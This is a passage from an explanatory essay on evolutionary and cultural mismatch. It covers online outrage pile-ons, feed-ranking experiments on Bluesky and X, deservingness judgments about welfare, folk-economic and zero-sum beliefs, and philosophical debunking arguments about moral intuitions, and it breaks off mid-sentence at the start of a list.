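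A follow-up examined opinions of the offender in seven studies with 3,406 people, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. As the number of angry replies grew, observers became more convinced that condemning the offender was normal, but they also thought the outrage was excessive and felt more sympathy for the offender. Sawaoka's thesis, *Viral outrage*, explains that these reactions had opposite effects and weakened each other. So the extra 4,990 rebukes may hurt the offender a great deal while adding little to the public's disapproval.

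These studies are good evidence that people judge the same comment differently as more people join in. But participants judged the pile-on as outside observers, and someone who has just read an infuriating post may pay less attention to how many others have replied.

### When thousands of voices are needed

Ten complaints may be enough for a rude remark, but not for a government that imprisons its critics. Rost and colleagues include politicians and companies among the popular targets of online outrage, and either can easily ignore ten complaints. The Psychologist describes a paper which argues that outrage doesn't deserve its bad reputation, because it can motivate people to act together against injustice. In such cases people want their complaints to add up, and a protest may fail if people stay at home because others have already complained.

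The better rule still works here if people set the right total. If an injustice warrants 5,000 voices, the 4,000th person should speak because the total is still too small. The original rule, under which everyone always speaks, works for this injustice but gives a terrible result for the rude remark. The mismatch therefore comes from applying one rule to targets that differ enormously in power and in the harm they have done. Nobody can measure the right total exactly, and people will often disagree about it, but a reader can at least ask whether the target is a powerful institution or a private person who has already received thousands of replies.

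In *Can online viral outrage change hearts and minds*, Sawaoka warns that constant collective outrage may become less persuasive because it blurs the line between protest and bullying. He doesn't think people should stay silent about wrongdoing, however.

### Experiments that change the feed

A platform's feed is the stream of posts it shows each user, usually ranked by an algorithm designed to predict what will hold that user's attention. In three recent field experiments, researchers changed the ranking for randomly chosen users, which let them separate the effects of the ranking from differences between users.

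The first study took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which William Brady led and *Nature* published in 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 2,000 users saw one of three feeds. One ranked posts by how much engagement they were likely to attract, one showed the newest posts first, and one reduced the influence of toxic posts and of people who posted constantly. The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

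The researchers built their own engagement feed to resemble those on large platforms. In the reviews published with Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, one referee of the original plan objected that measuring what the feeds displayed was almost a check that the algorithms worked. The effects on users are more informative. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents, but their posting, liking and sharing did not measurably differ.

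*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed users' exposure to only the most divisive political posts. The 1,256 participants used X for ten days with a browser extension that could reorder their feeds after the third day. Software identified posts that expressed attitudes such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their usual feeds.

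Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. Anger while reading fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second. These changes in anger were gone by the survey after the experiment, and how often people posted or shared did not change significantly.

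For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned X users in the United States to either the platform's algorithmic feed or its newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Those who switched from the newest-first feed to the algorithm became more conservative in their policy priorities and views of current events, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Those who switched from the algorithm to the newest-first feed showed no comparable change.

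Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. Some of an algorithm's effects may last in this way, which may also help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithm with a newest-first feed.

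The results are easier to compare if one separates what people see from what they feel, believe and do:

| | Engagement feed on Bluesky | Divisive posts moved on X | Algorithm switched on at X |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw | Outrage and political content up 37%, then nearly 80% | Divisive posts down 91% or up 23% | More conservative content, and traditional media lower in the feed |
| What they felt | Less enjoyment than with the diversified feed after the election | Small changes in anger while reading and in warmth towards the other party | No change in feelings towards the parties |
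| What they believed | Their network was more hostile to opponents | Not a main outcome | Views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| What they did | No significant change | No significant change | Used X more and followed more conservative accounts |

Ranking clearly changes what people see, but its effects on feelings and beliefs are smaller, and none of these experiments showed that it makes people post more outrage. Such an effect may take longer than a few weeks to appear, or occur mainly in people who are new to a platform, as the findings on likes suggest. The two experiments on X found different effects on feelings towards political opponents. The results don't contradict each other, because Piccardi and colleagues moved only posts likely to affect those feelings, while X's algorithm changed the visibility of everything from activists' posts to news.

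### Ranking or evolved psychology

One objection to the mismatch explanation is that feed ranking may be enough to explain outrage on social media. The Bluesky users had the same evolutionary history whichever feed they received, yet some saw far more outrage than others. If a company can produce this difference by changing its ranking formula, the formula seems a better explanation than evolutionary history.

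But a formula that predicts engagement would not promote outrage if nobody clicked on it. *Morality in the anthropocene* argues that compassion for victims and the urge to punish offenders evolved in small, close-knit groups, and that algorithms and endless feeds can easily exploit them. Attending to every reported offence would have been sensible in such a group, because the listener probably dealt with the offender. On a platform with millions of users, there is always another offence to read about, and the reader will never meet most of the offenders.

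This is plausible, but the evidence that people are especially drawn to hostile material is mixed. In the earlier Twitter research, posts with moral and emotional words got more retweets. However, Piccardi and colleagues found that although political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, divisive political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Even a strong attraction to hostile material would not by itself show that the habit evolved in small groups. People can learn from newspapers to pay attention to scandal, and the experiments on likes show that they readily adjust to whatever a network rewards.

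A more modest claim of mismatch has better support. People judge what their community accepts by looking at how its members behave. This is reasonable in a village, where residents regularly see most of their neighbors and know who is always angry. In a ranked feed, a few extreme users can supply much of what everyone sees. Northwestern University reports that people with the engagement feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, while people with the diversified feed judged this more accurately. Whether the rule came from evolution, culture or experience, the feed has made the behavior people see a less reliable guide to what their community accepts.

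The diversified feed corrected the cue without requiring anyone to become less angry. Its users also enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than users of the engagement feed did, so a platform would not necessarily lose users by switching. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the experiment lasted only two months. A better feed would leave the summing problem largely unsolved, because 5,000 people could still see the same post and each send one reasonable reply.

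## Judging mass welfare and markets by the standards of small groups

Voters have to judge welfare programmes and markets that involve millions of people, nearly all of whom they will never meet. They may do this with rules suited to dealing with a neighbour who asks for help or a stranger who offers a swap.

### A rule for sharing with someone you know

The deservingness heuristic is the rule of helping people whose need comes from bad luck and withholding help from those who seem not to try. If a hard-working hunter breaks his leg and another family feeds him for a month, he will probably share meat with them once he can walk again. A healthy man who stays in camp while others hunt is less likely to repay them. The family gains by feeding someone only if he is likely enough to return the favour. They can't observe that likelihood directly, but they can estimate it from whether he hunts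 when he is able.

In *Who Deserves Help?*, Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues (2012) describe such sharing as small-scale social insurance that foragers needed to survive. They suggest that compassion and anger evolved to regulate it and now shape opinions about welfare policy. A taxpayer may feel compassion for an injured builder and anger at a man who refuses work, although neither will ever repay the taxpayer in person.

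### The same categories for a friend and for the state

Political scientists used to think people learned the heuristic, especially in individualistic countries with small welfare states, such as the United States. Petersen (2012), in *Social Welfare as Small-Scale Help*, argued that it rests on mental categories that evolved to regulate help between individuals. If so, people in very different welfare states should use it, and should apply it to government benefits as they do to a favour from a friend.

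Petersen's *Social Welfare and Evolved Intuitions about Helping* (2014) tested this in nationally representative surveys in the United States and Denmark. Participants learned about people receiving either help from a friend or welfare from the government. Some were in trouble because they were lazy, while others had been unlucky and were trying to improve their situation. Petersen then used a memory confusion protocol, which uses participants' mistakes in recalling people to infer how they sorted them. Someone who has sorted people by effort will often mix up two lazy people, but rarely a lazy person and an unlucky one.

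Americans and Danes paid equal attention to whether people were lazy or unlucky. They sorted people this way whether the help came from a friend or the government, and stopped keeping track of who was giving it.

The experiments make it unlikely that people have a special way of thinking about welfare claimants, but they can't show where the common way of thinking comes from. Danish and American children share toys with siblings and resent classmates who leave others to do the group project. They could learn the rule from these experiences and later apply it to state welfare. Denmark and the United States are also alike in many ways apart from welfare, so looking for the same categories in a society with very different customs would be a harder test.

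### Two sentences about a man on benefits

*Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (Aarøe and Petersen, 2014) reports a simpler experiment with about 1,000 people in each country. Each participant read one of three descriptions of a man on social welfare, chosen at random. The first gave no other details. In the second, he had always had a job until he lost it through a work injury, and he was very motivated to find another. In the third, he was clearly lazy and couldn't be bothered to look for work. Participants then said whether the eligibility rules should be stricter for people like him.

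When participants knew only that the man was on welfare, Americans were more sceptical than Danes. They were also more likely to associate welfare with laziness, while Danes were more likely to think of bad luck. When the man was described as an injured worker or as lazy, Americans' and Danes' opinions were statistically indistinguishable. Participants in both countries wanted to help the injured worker and reacted strongly against the lazy man.

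Few people anywhere would defend a man who can't be bothered to look for work, so the descriptions may have been too blunt to reveal smaller cultural differences, which do exist. Norwegians and Britons respond similarly to signs of deservingness in unemployed claimants, but Britons respond more strongly than Norwegians to such signs in disabled claimants.

People within a country differ too. *Deservingness heuristics drive redistributive choices, but weights on recipient effort vary* describes an experiment in which people could give money they had earned to recipients who differed in income and effort. When effort was clear, most people's choices reflected both need and effort, but some gave effort much more weight than others. According to *Who Cares If They Need Help?*, the effect of such signs on welfare opinions also depends on how strongly people believe in helping others in need.

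### Why the sick get more sympathy than the unemployed

In *The Deservingness Heuristic and the Politics of Health Care*, Jensen and Petersen (2017) found that people tend to classify the sick as deserving before consciously thinking about it. The researchers argue that this tendency produces broad public support for health care. Aarhus BSS (2016), the university faculty where both work, reports that people in many countries are very positive about health care but less willing to give money to the unemployed. The proposed evolutionary explanation is that, for most of human history, sickness and injury usually came from bad luck, whereas a healthy adult without food might not have looked for any.

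This cue may have become less reliable. Many illnesses in rich countries depend partly on smoking, drinking or diet, and a factory closure can put 2,000 hard-working people out of a job in one day. People who automatically treat sickness as bad luck and unemployment as a fault could therefore be too generous to some claimants and too harsh on others.

However, people's automatic sympathy for the sick can change when they learn how someone became ill. In survey experiments on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, Wu (2021) found that responsibility for an illness was the main influence on who people thought deserved coverage. It mattered more than whether the person was looking for work.

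Officials, like voters, use the heuristic. Halling, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deservingness at the Frontline*, note that frontline workers spontaneously judge whether welfare recipients are responsible for their own situation, and that these judgments affect the workers' behaviour. A claimant may therefore be judged twice, first by voters deciding whether to support a programme and then by staff at the benefits office.

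### One recipient and a hundred thousand

Petersen concludes that people should be wary of their intuitions about welfare programmes, because the solutions that come to mind most easily probably suited ancestral conditions better than modern ones. His experiments don't establish this, since a rule from small groups might also work well for a large programme. How well it works depends largely on how typical the recipients voters hear about are.

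Take a programme that pays 1 unit to each of 100,000 people. For the 95,000 who are trying to find work, the money does 3 units of good, because it keeps them housed and healthy until they succeed. For the other 5,000, it does no good at all. The average net benefit per recipient is

0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85.

A voter will put the net benefit at −1 if they treat one of the 5,000 as typical, and at 2 if they treat one of the 95,000 as typical. The second estimate is also wrong, but much closer.

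Hearing about more recipients helps only if they are a fair sample. If newspapers are 20 times as likely to write about a recipient who isn't trying as about one who is, 51% of the recipients in the news will not be trying. A reader who had read and believed hundreds of these stories, all of them accurate, would estimate the average benefit at about 0.46. In a camp of thirty people, nobody has to rely on such a sample because everyone can observe everyone else.

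Two welfare recipients became famous in Denmark. A politician presented a single mother, known as "Poor Carina", as an example of poverty, but many Danes thought her benefits were generous. "Lazy Robert" openly said he preferred welfare to low-paid work. After these cases, about four in ten Danes changed their opinions on social assistance, mostly becoming less supportive. Aarøe, quoted by Aarhus University, warns that politicians can easily have a big impact on public attitudes by calling recipients "lazy" or "unlucky".

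Acting on the heuristic may also have different consequences in a large programme. Suppose officials introduce a stricter test that stops payments to 80% of those who aren't trying and, by mistake, to 10% of those who are. The test saves 4,000 units on the first group. But it also cuts off 9,500 people in the second group. The programme was doing a net 2 units of good for each of them, so the loss is 19,000 units. The test would look better if it also persuaded idle recipients to find work. In the camp, people could refuse to feed the idle man without taking food from the injured hunter, because they knew who was idle and who was injured.

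Voters may also pay too much attention to how someone became poor. Four studies in *Need, Compassion, and Support for Social Welfare* found that a sudden misfortune, such as losing a job, increases compassion and support for welfare independently of how needy the person is. An engineer whose income has just fallen from $60,000 to $20,000 might therefore attract more sympathy than a cleaner who has never earned more than $15,000.

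### Where ideas about recipients come from

Many researchers explain attitudes to welfare by prejudice, the media and the design of the programmes. The political scientist Martin Gilens argued in *Why Americans Hate Welfare* that American opposition owes much to a stereotype of Black people as lazy, and to news coverage that exaggerated how many poor people were Black. Bo Rothstein, a Swedish political scientist, argued that means-tested benefits force voters and officials to ask who deserves them. They have less reason to ask this about a child allowance that every family receives.

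Group identity can also affect judgments of responsibility. Gollust and Lynch (2011), in *Who deserves health care*, found that whether Americans are told about health differences between races, classes or sexes affects how far they blame poor health on people's own behaviour rather than on biology or social conditions. People who apply the deservingness heuristic may therefore judge two patients from different groups differently, even when they have the same illness.

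These explanations fit Aarøe and Petersen's results quite well. Danes and Americans disagreed when they had to guess why the man was on welfare, but agreed once they knew. The heuristic may lead people everywhere to ask whether a claimant is trying, while prejudice, newspapers and the design of benefits influence how they answer. Voters seldom get reliable information about the typical recipient, so these influences probably explain much of the disagreement between countries.

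### From small exchanges to beliefs about the economy

Folk-economic beliefs are views about the economy held by people without training in economics. Boyer and Petersen (2017), in *Folk-economic beliefs*, try to explain why some of these views are so common even though they often conflict with elementary economics. Their answer resembles the idea that people understand large markets through instincts suited to small groups, on which the economist Friedrich Hayek built a moral argument.

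*Folk-economic beliefs* describes several mental systems for which there is independent evidence. Free-rider detection helps people notice who takes a benefit without contributing. Fairness-based partner choice helps them find partners who will share the gains from working together. People also have intuitions about ownership and a coalitional psychology for dealing with allies and rivals. Boyer and Petersen argue that news about modern markets activates these systems and produces intuitions that make some policies more appealing. For example, dealings with strangers may seem dangerous, and international trade may seem zero-sum, so that one side can gain only what the other loses.

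The model can be applied to four common beliefs:

| Belief | Cue | Intuition from small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Imports make us poorer | News that presents countries as rivals | A rival group's gain is our loss |
| Immigrants take our jobs and live on our benefits | Newcomers with a claim on shared resources | People should contribute before they take a share |
| Companies profit at their customers' expense | A seller who makes a lot of money | A fair partner would take less |
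| Rent controls make housing affordable | A landlord who raises the rent | Someone should make a greedy partner settle for less |

The last belief shows how an intuition that is right about one exchange can be wrong about a market. If a landlord has to cut a tenant's rent from $900 to $700 a month, the tenant is $200 a month better off. Suppose a city imposes the same cut on 1,000 flats, and the owners of 50 sell them to people who will live in them. The other 950 tenants still save $200 a month each, but future tenants have fewer flats to choose from. Those who can't find one may not connect their trouble with the rent control, because no landlord has treated them badly.

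### How imports come to look like a loss

The belief that imports make a country poorer could develop in five steps:

1. A newspaper reports that the country "lost" $50 billion last year in trade with its neighbour.
2. The two named groups and the score are cues of rivalry, so they activate the reader's coalitional psychology.
3. In a dispute over hunting grounds, whatever one group won, the other usually lost. The reader therefore assumes that the neighbour's gain is her own country's loss, and gives little thought to the goods it received for its money.
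4. She puts this into words as a belief that imports make the country poorer.
5. A tariff then seems like an obvious form of self-defence, and a politician can propose one without explaining how it would help.

This account assumes that people see other groups mainly as rivals. But foragers also traded with outsiders, as the northern Californians did with partners in other tribes. If both sides regularly gained from these exchanges, people could also have evolved to recognise a good bargain with foreigners. The account therefore needs an explanation of why news about trade makes people think of conflict with a rival group rather than exchange with a trading partner.

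### Objections to the evolutionary model

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with a set of commentaries. In one, critics point out that different combinations of evolved systems could explain the same belief. Hostility to imports, for example, might come from rivalry between groups, a sense that foreign workers are unfairly cheap, or a sense that foreign companies are free-riding on the home market. *Fairness, more than any other cognitive mechanism, is what explains the content* (2018) argues that many systems are involved but fairness is probably the most important.

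Boyer and Petersen partly answer this objection by citing independent evidence for the mental systems, so they didn't invent these systems to fit the beliefs. But evidence that people are good at detecting free-riders doesn't show that this ability produces their views on trade. Testing that would require an experiment that varies one cue and measures whether the belief changes. For instance, researchers could describe the same purchase as a deal between two countries or between two named people. If coalitional psychology explains hostility to trade, the first description should produce much more hostility.

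A second objection is that people may be extending what they have learned in everyday markets to the economy as a whole, as *Folk-economics* (2018) suggests. A household that spends more than it earns gets into debt, so people may reason that a country that buys more than it sells must get into debt too. This would still be a mismatch between a rule and a larger setting, but the rule would come from personal experience. *Not all folk-economic beliefs are best understood through our ancestral past* (2018) similarly argues that present-day exchange explains some of these beliefs better, and that Boyer and Petersen are too quick to dismiss economic ignorance as an explanation.

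Ignorance alone can't explain why so many people make the same mistake about trade, since we might expect people who knew nothing about it to hold no opinion or a variety of opinions. Bendixen (2019), in *Sense or non-sense?*, describes the evolutionary approach as an attempt to explain why some opinions about trade are more popular than others. But household budgeting is also nearly universal, so it could lead people to the same mistake even if evolution played no part.

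### Who gains from a bottle of olive oil

If hostility to trade came only from rivalry between groups, people should easily see that both sides gain from an ordinary purchase at a local shop. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021), in *Win–Win Denial*, asked participants whether each party to a simple exchange was better or worse off afterwards. Economists generally assume that a voluntary exchange leaves both parties better off, because otherwise one of them would have refused.

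Many participants disagreed. The supplement to *Win–Win Denial* gives the results for individual purchases in the first study, including these:

| Purchase | Both gain | Seller gains and buyer loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Olive oil for $8 | 46.5% | 34.9% |
| A Toyota for $33,000 | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| A chocolate bar for $2 | 46.5% | 27.9% |
| A shirt for $30 | 53.5% | 38.4% |
| A haircut for $15 | 60.5% | 19.8% |

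On average, participants thought the buyer of the Toyota was about as well off as before (−0.02) and the dealer was better off (3.09). Across four main studies and eight in the supplement, Johnson and colleagues consistently found that people thought buyers were less likely to benefit than sellers.

Some participants may have had good reasons for their answers. People do regret buying cars and chocolate, and "better off" can mean having more money. Johnson and colleagues think confusing money with wealth is an important part of the explanation. Someone who makes this mistake will notice the $8 that Jenny hands over in the grocery shop and overlook that she would rather have the oil.

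This result weakens the coalitional explanation of hostility to imports. Jenny and the grocer do not belong to rival groups, yet more than a third of participants thought that only the grocer gained. Someone who thinks this way about buying groceries can conclude, without any further intuition about foreigners, that a country loses when it buys foreign goods. The mistake about money may be enough to start this belief, though rivalry between nations could still strengthen it.

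### Family history and economic growth

The anthropologist George Foster, who studied rural Mexico, offered a different explanation in the 1960s. He thought that many societies share an "image of limited good", in which one person can gain only at another's expense. This view is reasonable in a village with little new technology and a nearly fixed amount of land. People may learn it there and pass it on to children who grow up in a richer economy.

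Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, tested a version of this idea by surveying about 20,400 US residents between October 2020 and July 2023. Participants rated how far they agreed with four statements that one group gains at another's expense, covering ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, countries that trade with each other, and income classes. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest (correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.57), so the researchers combined the answers into an index of zero-sum thinking from 0 to 1.

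They also asked about participants' parents and grandparents, and compared this family history with the index. These associations take account of age, sex, education, party and other characteristics:

| Family history | Difference in the index |
|---|---|
| Household income one step above parents', on a five-step scale | −0.02 |
| Born outside the United States | −0.04 |
| Born in the United States to an immigrant parent | −0.03 |
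| Black, with an ancestor known to have been enslaved | +0.02 |

Slavery enriched enslavers directly at the expense of the people they enslaved, so descendants may have learned that some people's wealth comes from others' losses. Immigrants, in contrast, often became better off without making their neighbours poorer.

The differences are small, since a typical participant is about 0.2 from the average on the index. People's views of the world may also affect how they remember their family's income, but Chinoy and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured social mobility by occupation. It is less clear why only upward mobility matters. If people simply learned from their family's fortunes, those whose families had become poorer should be more zero-sum, but the researchers found no significant sign of this.

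Similarly, in data from 72 countries, people whose country's economy grew faster during their first 20 years were less zero-sum as adults, even after controlling for age. An extra five percentage points of annual growth went with a zero-sum score about 0.02 lower. This may help explain why younger Americans are more zero-sum than older ones, since the incomes of the poorer half of the population grew much more slowly after 1970.

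Some beliefs seem to be passed down in families rather than picked up from the place where a person grows up. Participants' thinking was slightly less zero-sum if their grandparents had grown up in counties where many immigrants settled between 1860 and 1920. Immigration in that period to the county where participants themselves grew up made no measurable difference. Chinoy and colleagues call zero-sum thinking a "cultural mismatch" when it persists in situations that are no longer zero-sum. On this explanation, the thinking could have developed in conditions a grandparent lived through, such as a bad decade on a farm, rather than among hunter-gatherers.

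These findings are evidence against a fixed instinct that makes everyone see the economy as zero-sum, much as the link between markets and fairness is evidence against a fixed way of treating strangers. They are compatible with an evolved tendency that adjusts to experience. But if economic growth and family history can change the belief within a few generations, learning explains differences between people that the evolutionary model does not.

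Zero-sum thinking also cuts across party lines. People who score higher on it tend to support redistribution and affirmative action for women and African Americans, which are popular on the left, as well as stricter immigration rules, which are popular on the right. Someone who believes the rich gained their money at the expense of the poor will naturally want to return some of it, and may also fear that immigrants will gain at the expense of citizens.

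### When a belief about the economy is a mistake

*The evolutionary roots of folk economic beliefs?* (2023) points out that many folk-economic beliefs are incorrect by the standard of most economists' views. That is a sensible standard for claims about how an economy works. But imports can make some people poorer without making their country poorer, so those who say "imports make us poorer" may be right about themselves.

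Suppose a country buys a million shirts a year, and imports cut the price from $30 to $20. Buyers save $10 million. A domestic shirt factory that was only breaking even has to close, and its 200 workers each lose $20,000 in wages before they find new jobs, a total of $4 million. The country is $6 million better off. But if all the workers live in a town of 5,000 people who each buy one shirt, the town saves $50,000 and loses $4 million. A resident who says that imports have made "us" poorer is right about her neighbours. The gains are large enough for the government to compensate the workers in full, but she has no reason to assume that it will.

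Some situations are zero-sum. Two colleagues can't both get the only vacant promotion, and a family that buys the last house near a good school keeps another family out. Young Americans who grew up during decades of slow growth may also be describing their experience fairly accurately when they agree with zero-sum statements. Such agreement is therefore not always a mistake, and a high score on Chinoy and colleagues' index is not enough to establish a mismatch.

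A mistaken belief about trade may also do no harm to the person who holds it. A forager who chose a bad sharing partner might go hungry and learn from the mistake. A voter who supports a harmful tariff pays the same higher prices as a neighbour who opposed it, because one vote almost never decides an election. Neither can easily tell how much the tariff has added to the price of a shirt. The harm comes from millions of people voting on the same mistake, and they have little chance to learn from the result.

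## What mismatch implies about which moral intuitions to trust

A moral intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. Some philosophers have used mismatch to argue that people should perhaps stop trusting an intuition if it comes from a rule made for some other setting. They apply this argument to feelings such as the sense that a neighbour in trouble has a stronger claim to help than a foreigner in worse trouble, even though nobody can test such a feeling the way economists can check a belief about imports against prices and wages.

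### The argument and its missing premise

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The intuition comes from a rule that fitted an earlier setting.
2. The present case differs from that setting in a way that matters.
3. The intuition therefore gives little evidence about the present case.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it explains why people hold a view in a way that removes a reason for believing it. For example, suppose half of all dealings harm someone, and people feel alarm in 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Someone who feels alarm can then be 90% sure of harm. If people in a new setting still feel alarm in 90% of harmful dealings but also in 60% of harmless ones, alarm raises the chance of harm only from 50% to 60%. Alarm is then weak evidence, but most of the dealings that cause it are still harmful. Debunking an intuition shows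 that people need some other reason to believe it, not that it is false.

The premise about origins is often hard to establish if it refers to genes. Experiments on deservingness, for instance, couldn't show whether people inherit their categories or learn them as children. But the argument works equally well for a rule someone learned from her grandparents, provided the rule developed in a different setting.

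People may keep correcting their intuitions, which is a bigger problem for the mismatch argument. Greene (2017) discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's complaint that researchers, including Greene, have been too negative about moral intuition. Some researchers on moral learning think people revise their intuitions whenever events surprise them. If so, an old heuristic can adapt to a new setting within a person's lifetime. But someone who gives money to a distant clinic usually gets too little feedback to revise their intuitions this way.

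A case can also be new without differing in a way that makes intuitions about it less reliable. People can recognise a walking figure from a few moving points of light, although their ancestors never saw such a display. A change gives us reason to distrust an intuition only if it breaks the link between a cue and what the cue used to indicate, or alters the consequences of acting on the intuition.

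The argument also assumes that the rule tracked something morally relevant in its first setting, though its users often leave this premise out. The foragers who killed strangers for omitting the proper ritual may have kept their camps safe, and a traveller who feels the same hostility in an airport may well be following a mismatched rule. But if killing those strangers was wrong at the time, the hostility was never good evidence of how to treat anyone, and the change of setting did not make it less reliable. Rules can spread because they help people survive, whether or not they lead people to act rightly. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to say what the rule used to track and why that mattered morally, and they can answer only the first question from historical evidence.

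### A child in a pond and a child abroad

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked his readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer explained this by arguing that people ought to prevent something very bad when they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. A gift to famine relief can also save a life, so he concluded that people ought to give much more than they do. Few people feel this obligation, and *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* reports that people feel more obliged to rescue a child drowning in front of them than to help one far away.

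Singer's original argument relies on a moral principle and the claim that distance makes no moral difference, not on evolution. Mismatch helps him explain why so many people feel that distance does matter. For most of human history, people could save a nearby child but not one on another continent, so they had no use for a rule about distant children.

This explanation is most convincing if nearness was a cue for being able to help. Someone who saw a child fall into a river could often reach the child in time, while someone who heard about it days later could not. A bank transfer can now help a child thousands of kilometres away. Almost every moral view treats the ability to help as relevant, so the missing premise is easy to supply, and we have much less reason to trust the feeling that distance excuses people.

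But nearness probably also stood for social ties. The people nearby were usually those with whom one shared food and danger, and many philosophers think such ties are themselves reasons to help. The two cases also differ in ways other than distance. The passer-by is the only person who can save the child and will see whether the rescue succeeds, while the donor is one of millions who could help, has to trust a charity, and will receive another appeal next week.

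A variation on Singer's example isolates the effect of distance. Suppose a woman in Norway is watching a pond in Kenya on a screen, sees a child fall in, and is the only person who can steer a remote-controlled boat to the rescue. Most people would probably say she must do it, even if she ruins an expensive boat. If so, they don't think distance excuses her. This supports Singer's claim about distance, but it leaves open how much a donor's uncertainty and the endless appeals should reduce what she owes.

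### Trusting intuition in unfamiliar cases

In his 2005 article *Moral Heuristics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally that people make many moral judgments by rules of thumb that usually work well but misfire out of context. For example, many people prefer a less protective airbag to one that would save more lives overall but has a tiny chance of itself killing the driver. Anger at betrayal makes sense when a bodyguard attacks his employer, but an airbag can't betray anyone, and a driver who avoids the better one is more likely to die. We can fairly safely call this a mistake because the drivers themselves want to survive.

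Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, compares the moral mind to a camera in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013). Emotional reactions are like the camera's automatic settings, which are quick but inflexible. Conscious reasoning is like its manual mode, which is slow but can handle unusual conditions. Greene thinks good moral judgment needs both.

In a 2014 article, Greene argued that automatic reactions can work well only if trial and error has shaped them. That experience may come from people's biological ancestors, as with the fear of snakes, from earlier members of their culture, as with the fear of guns, or from their own lives, as when a child touches a hot stove. Greene suspects that none of these has prepared people for problems such as climate change and global poverty. He writes that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people had reliably good intuitions about unfamiliar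 moral problems, so they should rely more on reasoning when they face one.

Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, objects that Greene never makes clear what counts as an unfamiliar problem. Greene's own example is learning to drive. No early human drove, but a learner already knows how to judge distances and coordinate her hands and eyes, and has probably spent years as a passenger. Disease is an age-old problem, yet each decision about a patient involves a new combination of history, money and available treatments. Because nearly every problem is partly familiar and partly new, Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar problems.

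Greene's definition of an unfamiliar problem as one with which people have inadequate experience also risks circularity. To know that their experience is inadequate, one would already have to know that their intuitions about the problem are poor. A narrower claim about a particular cue, such as one about the link between nearness and the ability to help, avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require deciding whether global poverty as a whole is "unfamiliar".

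Greene also suggests a test that does not rely on history. If two people agree on the facts but have conflicting intuitions about what to do, at least one of the intuitions is wrong. Until they know which, both people should trust their intuitions less.

Greene also argues, more controversially, that people should lean towards consequentialism when a problem is unfamiliar. Consequentialist judgments aim at the best overall outcome, while deontological judgments put duties and rights first, even when breaking them would have better results. He bases this on the theory that deontological judgments come mainly from automatic reactions and consequentialist ones from reasoning. However, Dale and Gawronski note in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists reject this theory on empirical grounds. The narrower argument about cues doesn't need it, since either kind of judgment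 could rely on an outdated cue.

### Berker's objection and Greene's reply

Much of the debate concerns an imaginary case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people object to pushing him, though many would pull a switch to divert the trolley from five people towards one. Singer explains this difference by saying that people evolved a strong reaction to acts like hitting and strangling, because violence in small groups always took such forms. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether someone kills by a method that existed a million years ago or by one only two hundred years old.

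Berker (2009) replies in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that evolution also shaped people's tendency to count lives, and even their ability to do mathematics. An evolved origin therefore can't discredit the reluctance to push the man without discrediting much else. Calling the reluctance a heuristic doesn't discredit it either. Psychologists know the correct answer when they test a shortcut for estimating probabilities, so they can show that it goes wrong, but in ethics the correct answer is what people are arguing about. Berker notes that Sunstein himself had made a similar point.

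Greene and Singer can still argue that the intuition responds to something morally irrelevant, such as the use of bare hands. Berker thinks this is their best argument, but also that it makes the science redundant. The claim that the use of bare hands is irrelevant is a moral judgment reached without science, and anyone who accepts it already has a reason to discount the intuition, whatever its history and whichever part of the brain produces it.

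In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a reply he describes as work in progress, Greene (2010) accepts that a moral premise is needed but holds that the science contributes to the argument too. His example is research showing that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. Concluding that some of these decisions are unfair also requires the premise that race ought to be irrelevant, which no experiment can prove. But without the research, someone who fully accepted that premise might still think the juries were fair.

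Another of Greene's examples is an argument from mismatch. A half-brother and half-sister meet as adults, fall in love, and have operations that make it almost impossible for them to have children. Many people feel that their relationship is wrong. Greene supposes that this feeling evolved because children of close relatives are more likely to have genetic diseases. He adds the moral premise that the harm an act caused in the past is irrelevant if the act no longer causes similar harm. If the relationship does no other harm, the feeling alone gives no reason to condemn it. Greene admits that someone could still have another reason to condemn it.

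He also has evidence about the footbridge. In a 2009 experiment, he and his colleagues asked separate groups whether it was acceptable to make the man fall in front of the trolley by various methods:

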